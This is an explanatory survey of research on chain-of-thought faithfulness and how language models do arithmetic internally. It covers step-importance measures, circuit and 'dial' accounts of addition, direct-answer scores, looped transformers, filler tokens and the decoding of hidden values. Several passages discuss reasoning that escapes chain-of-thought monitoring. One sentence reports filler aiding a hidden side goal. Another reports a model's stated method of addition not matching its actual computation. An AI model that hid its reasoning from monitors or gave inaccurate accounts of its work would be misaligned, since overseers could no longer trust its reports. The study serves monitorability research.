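A reader who wants to know how a model solved a problem will usually look for the steps that seem decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how often that works. They cut a trace just before a step and had the model finish it 50 times, then did the same just after the step. The importance of the step is

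advantage = (share of runs that reach the original answer after the step) − (share that reach it before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Only the second sentence made a difference, though the two look equally important. It raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to find a sign error.

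Du and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models on school word problems and competition mathematics. Few steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points (about 1.8% of all steps for the smallest model). Traces for easier problems were less likely to contain such a step.

Language models did poorly when asked to pick out these steps from the text. Models trained specifically for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important were in fact important, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a right answer. Random choice would have given about 2%. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect judge to about 61% on wrong-answer traces and 72% on right-answer traces.

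A step can also be necessary and still have an advantage of zero, because advantage measures only whether the step changed the likely outcome. If a model always writes a carry of 1 after adding 9 and 7, its chance of reaching 86 is the same just before the carry as just after it. But changing the carry to 0 might produce 76, which would show that the rest of the calculation relies on the carry. Editing a step is therefore the more informative test for routine arithmetic, where a capable model's steps rarely vary.

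### Unreliable explanation or working memory

Researchers draw two different conclusions from this evidence. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that people should not read traces as a record of reasoning at all. It relies mainly on the maze experiments, and suggests that traces may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the text means. Unmentioned hints and performative steps are also reasons for caution, since both can occur in traces that look reasonable.

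METR prefers to think of the trace as a scratchpad for work that the model can't do in its activations alone. On this view, a trace is informative when the task requires it and may contribute little to the answer when it doesn't. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish traces that form part of the computation from traces that rationalize its result. They credit Lanham and colleagues, and Emmons and colleagues' *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), with showing that harder tasks make models rely on their traces.

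Li, Damianou and colleagues found some further evidence in the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model that judged whether requests were safe. An inserted error caused a lasting change in the activations when it changed the model's verdict, but otherwise its effect soon faded. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers had sorted the cases by whether the verdict changed, and a changed verdict requires some lasting change inside the model.

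The working-memory view fits the arithmetic results better. Answers to algebra problems followed edited traces much more often than answers to easy science questions did. Larger models needed traces less for the same sums, and irrelevant traces did not help with long word problems. But needing a trace doesn't guarantee that every line in it is correct or that it mentions everything that influenced the answer. The models with jumbled openings needed traces that a reader could not have understood.

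A test on 29 + 57 is therefore weak evidence about a model's traces for long multiplications. Researchers should first find the length at which the model's direct answers begin to fail, and then edit carries and partial products in problems beyond that length. Stronger models will probably need longer problems, so researchers have to repeat the test for each new model.

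## Comparing the written method with the one inside the network

After a network adds the units column of 29 + 57, its scratchpad contains a 6 and a carry of 1. The scratchpad doesn't show how the network got those values from 9 and 7, because that computation took place inside forward passes. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out how it adds.

### Looking inside a forward pass

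In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons, called an MLP, then processes each position separately. Each neuron responds to certain inputs by adding a fixed pattern to the block's output.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used three common methods to study direct answers to problems such as 226 − 68:

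- *Reading activations.* They trained probes to predict the answer from the activations at each layer and position. In Llama3-8B, this worked well only at the last position, the equals sign, and only from about halfway up the network. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it.
- *Replacing activations*, or activation patching. They ran the model on another problem, 21 + 17, and saved its activations. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and swapped in the saved output of a single attention head or MLP. If the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that component matters.
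- *Removing components*, or ablation. They replaced the output of every component outside a suspected set with its average. The components they kept preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer.

In this account, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the upper half of the network build up the answer.

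Individual neurons can be hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. For this reason, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a second network to imitate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The imitation uses 30 million units called features, which respond to one recognizable thing more often than neurons do. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and draw the result as a graph. Because the graph describes the imitation, they test whether it also holds for the original model by suppressing or swapping features there.

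### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer.

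The last-digit path works like a memorized addition table, and the model uses it for more than arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature for 6 and 9 helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is used in the original model as well as in its imitation.

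The researchers then had the model answer 36 + 59 in one word and asked how it had got 95. The model's written answer was that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But the graph for the one-word answer contained the same features as before, which produce a rough estimate and a last digit instead of adding column by column. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add through weight adjustments that need not follow any explanation.

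The model's explanation would be valid as a trace, but as an account of how the model got 95, it is false or at best leaves out the main process. The graphs capture only part of what the network does, so it could also have carried in some form alongside the two paths. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which does not use an imitation network, reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. This makes it less likely that the addition example is a quirk of the method or the model.

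In this example, the model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. The example therefore doesn't show that models ignore scratchpads. If the model had written 6 + 9 = 15 first, later passes would have had the 15 as input, and only a test such as editing the carry could show whether they used it. The model would also have had to get 15 from 6 and 9 somehow, perhaps with the same memorized table.

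Comparing a whole trace by hand with the activations behind it would take too long for routine use. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, automated a rough version. They translated the activations at points along a trace into words the model was disposed to produce, then trained a classifier to separate faithful traces from unfaithful ones. On Qwen3's traces for algebra problems, its balanced accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 67.3% for a language model acting as judge. The classifier learned from labelled traces, so its results depend on the quality of those labels, and it doesn't identify the method a model used for a sum.

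### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. Both rules apply to 226 − 68. Neither rule is enough on its own to produce 158, but many such rules together can raise its score above those of other numbers.

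The researchers found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate answers. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule the researchers had defined in advance. A match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems the rule covered.

Ablation provides stronger evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model could still solve many of the covered problems because other rules also contributed to the right answer. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more.

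They also tested why the model gets some problems wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of applicable rules doesn't explain the errors. But the neurons gave the correct answer a slightly weaker total push. A model can therefore have plenty of relevant rules and still make a mistake, because the rules don't respond in every case they should or don't favour the right number strongly enough.

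### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account, based on how networks represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the activations for a number have one component that grows steadily with the number and several that trace circles as it increases, which together form a generalized helix.

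On a dial with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the result wraps round after a full turn. Here is 36 + 59 on the four dials that the study identified:

| Period of the dial | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
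| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is at or near 95 |

The dial with period 100 would be enough if the network could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error can turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 2, neighbours are on opposite sides, so they are easier to tell apart.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number with a reconstruction from nine quantities: the steady component and two coordinates for each dial. At the most effective layer, restoring the original activations raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, the reconstruction raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose statistical summary with nine quantities raised it by 6.13. The dials therefore contain most of the information the model uses for addition. However, the researchers could not find the step that adds the two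 angles, and they suggest this method may be one of several working together.

### Where the two accounts meet

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that missing step in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. Disabling them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that layer, more than 99% of the total, reduced it only to 86%.

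The 28 neurons form groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to certain combinations of inputs and pushes the activations in a particular direction on its group's dial. The pushes add up to an arrow pointing to the sum. The group for period 2 has just two neurons. When the researchers disabled both, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to its neighbours, as expected if this dial separates odd from even.

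The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, sometimes answered 114, and never answered with a month.

For addition, the narrow rules and the dials can describe the same process. A neuron that responds when the sum is odd looks like a heuristic on its own, but it is also one half of the dial with period 2. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku resemble a rough reading of a large dial plus an exact reading of the dial with period 10, although nobody has shown that Claude's features work this way.

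The accounts still conflict over how much the dials explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as only part of a wider mechanism, and found that about 45% of the neurons important to each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's reconstruction did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5. Feucht and colleagues tested only addition and questions that amount to addition. To change the model's answers by moving the dials, they had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

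Different networks may use different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether dials appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the training procedure affects which representation the model learns. The studies of Llama, GPT-J and Pythia all used numbers that fit in one token. A model with one token per digit needs an additional method to combine the digits first.

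### A model that learned to multiply without writing

The comparison is more direct when the network used to write out its steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, at first with written steps. For 12 × 34, the steps in their format contain the partial products 48 and 360 and their total, 408. After each pass through the training data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps in every example, until only the problem and the answer remained.

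The resulting model answered every test problem correctly without writing any intermediate steps. The same network trained only on answers got fewer than 1% of the problems right, and so did a twelve-layer network trained that way. Both still got about 80% of individual digits right. They learned the digits at the ends of the answer but stopped improving on the middle ones, which depend on more pairs of digits.

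The successful model stores products of single digits and collects them by column. The table shows this method for 347 × 28.

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 4 × 8 + 7 × 2 = 46 | 5 | 51 | 1 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 32 | 5 | 37 | 7 | 3 |
| Thousands | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

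In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, and the network stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. In the second layer, other heads retrieve the products for the column the model is about to write. A probe could read the column totals (56, 51, 37 and 9 in this example) far more accurately from this model's activations than from the failed model's.

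The model learned to write different steps from these. The training traces for 347 × 28 would have listed the row products 347 × 8 and 347 × 20, which each combine products from several columns. The reverse-engineering is only partial, so the network may also compute those row products somewhere. But its use of columns suggests that removing a trace during training can leave a model with a different method from the one it once wrote out. The old traces would then be a poor guide to how the model now multiplies.

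Bai and colleagues tested how much the column totals matter by training a new two-layer model to predict them from its own activations as it produced each digit. The model reached 99% accuracy without learning from any traces. They concluded that ordinary training doesn't encourage transformers to link digits that are far apart. Wei argues that multiplication doesn't inherently involve distant digits, because on a suitable grid each step needs only neighbouring cells. Both can be right if the difficulty comes from writing the problem as a single line of text.

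*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* revises the conclusion about ordinary training. A six-layer model trained only on answers to four-digit multiplications reached 89% accuracy with spaces between digits and 1% without them. Two more training runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%. The researchers suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one.

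At the space before a digit, the activations for different carries lie around a ring, and the angle shows the size of the carry. The researchers paired problems with different carries into a column, 5 in one and 10 in the other, but nearly always the same sum of digit products for that column. For one of the middle columns, they replaced the activations at that position alone, and 84% of the time the digit changed to the one the other carry would give. Because the sums of digit products nearly always matched, the position might hold the column's total instead of the carry alone.

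Unlike the studies of Llama and GPT-J, this one found an explicit value that passes from column to column. The researchers see no contradiction, because training on general text never required those larger models to learn a systematic way of carrying. Their own model was trained on a million multiplications, selected to include plenty of carries.

### What smaller steps reveal

The same researchers also trained a model that wrote its steps. It reached 100% accuracy, but they didn't analyse it because written steps would leave "nothing left to find inside the network". That overstates what a trace reveals, because the trace contains the values between steps, while the network still computes each step in its activations. Two models could produce the same trace for 9 + 7 = 16 even if one used a memorized table and the other added angles.

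This difference matters for predicting whether the model will get the next line right. The size of each step determines how much a tester must leave unchecked. Adding two digits and a carry has only 200 different cases, so a tester can try all of them. Multiplying a three-digit number by a single digit has 9,000 cases, and multiplying two four-digit numbers has 81 million. With larger steps, a tester has to sample and may miss a rule that fails on rare combinations.

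Even a complete test of small steps applies only to the setting tested, because a rule that is correct for every familiar problem can be wrong for a longer one. Shintani's small models were trained on all 200 cases but still treated the hundreds place in longer sums as a carry signal. Their internal scores at that place were much higher for the digit that would signal a carry, or its absence, than for the correct digit, until training examples aimed at the mistake reversed this.

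Questions about months show how writing out a smaller step can expose this kind of failure. For intervals of up to twelve months, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% correctly, and most of its mistakes came when the answer went past December. Feucht and colleagues took questions the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, and moved the activations into an addition problem. The model then gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had gone wrong when converting the sum to a month, such as 30 to June. If it wrote 10 + 20 = 30 before naming the wrong month, a reader could see that the error came after the addition.

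## Measuring what a model can compute without writing it down

If a model can multiply 347 by 28 without writing anything, a correct list of partial products is weak evidence of how it got 9716. It may have needed the partial products 2776 and 6940, or it may have learned to show working for answers it could reach anyway. If the model instead fails on such problems whenever it has to answer immediately, the written steps must be helping in some way. A tester should therefore measure a model's *direct-answer score*, the share of problems it gets right with no written steps, before drawing conclusions from the steps it writes.

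A high score doesn't show that a model ignores its traces. Testing that still requires editing them.

### Keeping the model from writing

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes a typical test of 13 models on 1,000 problems of each kind. The prompt told the model to answer immediately and included ten example questions with answers but no working. The researchers turned off reasoning in the provider's settings and, where they could, started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token had to begin the answer. A program generated the problems, so the models are unlikely to have memorized many of the answers.

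A test of what a model can compute without writing it down can go wrong if the model writes some of its work anyway. Some providers hide the reasoning trace, so a tester has to confirm from the reported token counts that the model did no hidden writing. The model can also use the answer itself as working space. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and a model with one token per digit needs a forward pass for each. Later passes can use the digits already written, so a direct answer isn't always the result of a single pass.

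The way a provider runs a model also affects its score. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of four-digit multiplications right through a commercial service, but 90.6% when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves. Some changes to the prompt made the same model stop using the short answer format and produce long outputs, and its score fell almost to zero. A tester who looked only at the score could have mistaken this change in format for an inability to multiply.

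A direct-answer score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. A different prompt might raise it, so a low score doesn't prove that the model needs to write out its reasoning.

### Scores in 2026

Baherwani and colleagues tested models on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations and on products of two four-digit numbers. The table shows direct-answer scores for seven of the models.

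| Model | Nested operations | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 99.3% |

*The provider didn't let the researchers write the start of the reply.

Most of these models did far better on multiplication than on nested operations, which fits the theory that nested expressions need more operations in sequence than products do. But a network like DeepSeek V3, which has about 60 layers, should be able to do seven operations in a row. The low scores on nested arithmetic therefore probably reflect what the models learned rather than a fixed limit, and GPT-5.5's near-perfect score supports this.

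A test in September 2026 compared GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra when neither model wrote any steps. Both got all 500 arithmetic problems right. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra 77%. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Astra did much worse on KenKen, a number puzzle in which groups of digits in a grid must produce given results. It solved 15% of the puzzles, and GPT-5.5 solved 3%. KenKen usually requires trying out digits and backtracking, which may be hard to do without writing.

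The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rated mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without writing any steps, the model Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a single figure can't show how uneven Astra's abilities are.

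A valid trace from GPT-5.5 for a four-digit multiplication is therefore weak evidence of how the model got the answer. Testers will need longer or more deeply nested problems to find ones where such a model depends on its trace.

### Why the scores are rising

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that direct-answer reasoning improves with some changes to the architecture and with lower *perplexity* in the base model. The base model is the model that training on general text produces, before any further training.

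Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. An average loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time.

Training on general text mainly aims to improve prediction, so developers can raise direct-answer scores without trying to. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that prediction quality and direct-answer scores are strongly correlated, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across models doesn't by itself identify the cause, since models that predict text better often also have more parameters and training data. Whatever the cause, a tester's direct-answer scores go out of date quickly.

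### Networks that use their layers more than once

A *looped* transformer sends activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers also call this recurrent depth. Running a block of 100 layers ten times gives 1,000 layers' worth of computation without adding parameters. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that looping is commercially appealing because a developer can get more out of a smaller and cheaper model.

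Looping weakens the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that sufficiently long calculations must pass through written text. At one operation per layer, a 100-layer network that runs through its layers ten times could do 1,000 successive operations before writing anything. A network of the same size without looping would have to write at least nine times along the way. If the number of loops is fixed, the argument still applies to longer calculations, so one with 10,000 operations would need written steps. The argument fails completely only if the network can loop more often for longer problems.

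According to Hashim, the news outlet *The Information* cited an anonymous source in September 2026 when it reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Hashim wrote. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If an ordinary network had 100 layers and a looped one had twice that depth, the 1,000 operations would still have to pass through written tokens at least four times. At that depth, looping would shorten the traces a model needs, but the model would still need them.

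Even if the report is right, looping may not explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics. A better base model could also have produced that lead, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

Baherwani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Hao and colleagues that feeds a model's last activations back in as its next input, with no token in between. The model's chain of intermediate results is then as long as the one in an ordinary trace, but people can't read it.

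### Training that removes the written steps

A developer can also train an ordinary transformer to answer without writing out its reasoning steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that wrote its steps and gradually removed them during fine-tuning. Baherwani and colleagues report that the resulting model solved over 50% of a standard set of school word problems with no visible reasoning. The four-digit multiplication model that Bai and colleagues analyzed was also trained this way.

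A tester who found that the original model depended on its written reasoning could not assume that the fine-tuned model did too, even if it still wrote out its reasoning when asked.

Developers have reasons to train models to reason without writing out the steps. Baherwani and colleagues point out that short outputs cost less to produce, and that competitors can't train their own models on reasoning that isn't in the output.

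### Dots between the question and the answer

*Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, are placed between the question and the answer and carry no information about the problem. They give the network more positions at which to compute. At each one, every layer can process the question again, and the network can use the results when it begins the answer.

Unlike a written carry, a dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so it can't pass a result back to the lower layers. Filler therefore lets a network do more operations in parallel but not more in sequence, so the theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* on long series of rearrangements still applies.

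Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler dots in 2023. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarizes later work. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after special training on worked steps that could run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues found that models trained on general text with special pause tokens improved on a range of tests, while adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

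Greenblatt then found that recent commercial models benefit without any such training. On questions that require combining three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. In the September 2026 test, 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points.

Baherwani and colleagues repeated their arithmetic tests with the numbers from 1 to 100 inserted before each answer. The table shows the change in percentage points.

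| Model | Nested operations | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.6 | +5.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

None of the seven models with downloadable weights gained clearly from counting on nested operations, though four of them did gain on multiplication. Qwen3-235B, which started at 11% on nested operations, didn't gain from any of the 17 kinds of filler the researchers tried on that task.

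The largest reported gain is the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested operations, but the researchers couldn't write the start of its reply, and they warn that its scores may reflect a biased selection of problems. The margin of error on its score with filler corresponds to only about 80 problems, if the other models' margins correspond to 1,000. The two scores may therefore come from quite different sets of problems.

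Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, but neither method produced a benefit from filler that lasted into testing. Reinforcement learning led the model to strongly favour certain fillers, such as the names of colours and fruits. In other experiments, filler sometimes helped a model pursue a hidden side goal while it worked on the visible task.

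### Gains that don't come from working on the question

A higher score with filler doesn't prove that the network used the extra positions to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues found that the effect depended on the choice of filler and on the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. If only the extra positions mattered, any filler of the same length should have helped about equally.

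The researchers then blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples, so the network can't have been multiplying at those positions, where it had no access to the numbers. The researchers suggest that the filler may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention or by shifting the position of the answer.

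Brauer and colleagues got a different result on other tasks. When they moved the filler in front of the question, where it could not attend to the question either, the benefit disappeared. Both explanations may therefore be right, each for different tasks. Anyone who wants to attribute a gain to hidden computation needs one of these controls.

### Solving equations over a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues studied cases in which the network does seem to work on the problem. One task uses short systems of equations with meaningless variable names. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The intermediate values are 2 × 51 = 102, 102 − 21 = 81 and 3 × 81 = 243, and the answer is 243 − 79 = 164.

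DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of 800 such problems without filler and 61% with it. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36% with filler. Neither model had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Kimi K2.5 had, and with its written reasoning turned off, it improved from 31% without filler to 46% with it. On a simpler addition task, dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less.

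In contrast to these gains, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler did not help DeepSeek V3.2 on nested arithmetic. Those problems take five to seven operations, while the equations take only four. Filler may help only when the network can nearly finish the calculation within its layers. The model versions and prompts also differed, so this explanation remains untested.

Brauer and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the dots. They took two problems with the same final question but different middle values, such as 81 and 90, and replaced the network's activations at the dots in the first problem with those from the second. If the network uses the middle value stored at the dots, its answer should move from 3 × 81 − 79 = 164 towards 3 × 90 − 79 = 191.

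When all possible tokens were ranked by the probability the model gave them, the exchange moved the second problem's answer from about 236th place to about 15th across 409 pairs. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it switched to the second problem's answer in only 6.4%. Most changes produced a wrong number. The dots therefore affect the answer and carry information about the middle value, but that information probably also reaches the answer by other routes.

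In another task, the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Exchanging only the 12 dots where the first number was easiest to detect had 93% of the effect of exchanging all the dots. Exchanging the other 41 had little effect, so the model had apparently stored the first number in a particular part of the row.

### How this differs from a written trace

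Brauer and colleagues looked for these values with the *logit lens*, which converts activations from lower layers into probabilities for the next token. The network itself does this only with its top layer. If 81 gets the highest probability of any number at a dot, the activations there probably represent 81. The researchers compared three versions of the equation task, with 500 problems each.

| Before the answer | Where the intermediate values appear |
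|---|---|
| Nothing | All at the position of the answer, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers |
| 25 dots | In the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots |
| Written steps | Each value just before the position where the model writes it |

The calculation in a written trace moves forward along the text, so a reader can match each value to a line. The calculation over the dots mainly moves upward through the layers, and no single dot corresponds to one step. This pattern looks more like a direct answer spread over more positions than a written solution with the words removed. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't prove the network uses two different algorithms.

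The order of the dots matters somewhat. When DeepSeek V3 added numbers from two facts, the first number appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum in the top layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them, which a reader could not have known from the output.

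### Reading the hidden values

Brauer and colleagues therefore reply to worries about hidden computation that people can still inspect it, even when it isn't in the text. They tested this with a method that needs no labelled examples and no training:

1. Apply the logit lens to every dot in the upper half of the network's layers.
2. Subtract the average result over many problems, which removes tokens that are always likely.
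3. Add up the scores for each token and keep the top 50.
4. Give the list to another language model, without the question or the answer, and ask it which values the first model was working with.

Across four tasks and two models, the language model's first two guesses included the correct values in 82% to 94% of cases, using the better of two judges. This range covers only problems that the original model had answered correctly. Without a judge, the top two tokens included the correct values in 35% to 85% of cases.

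The judge helped much more on some tasks than on others. For the sum of two facts in DeepSeek V3, it raised the success rate from 35% to 82%, but the rate fell back to 36% when the researchers removed all the words from the list and left only the numbers. The judge had been relying on clues such as the names of chemical elements. For the equations, which offer no such clues, the middle value was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases with or without a judge. This second 82% is the more relevant figure for plain arithmetic.

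A list of decoded values can't replace a written trace. When the decoding method failed, it often returned a number that was off by one or another value from the same calculation. If it returned 82 instead of 81, a checker couldn't tell whether the network had subtracted wrongly or the readout was slightly off. A checker who finds 82 in a written trace knows that the line is wrong.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that divide cleanly into steps whose values have names, such as a number or a city. The logit lens can miss values that the network doesn't represent in terms of tokens. For example, the ring of carries in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* may not show up as a list of digits. The method also needs the full activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Astra. None of the models in these experiments had an incentive to conceal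 its calculation, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on a model trained to do so.
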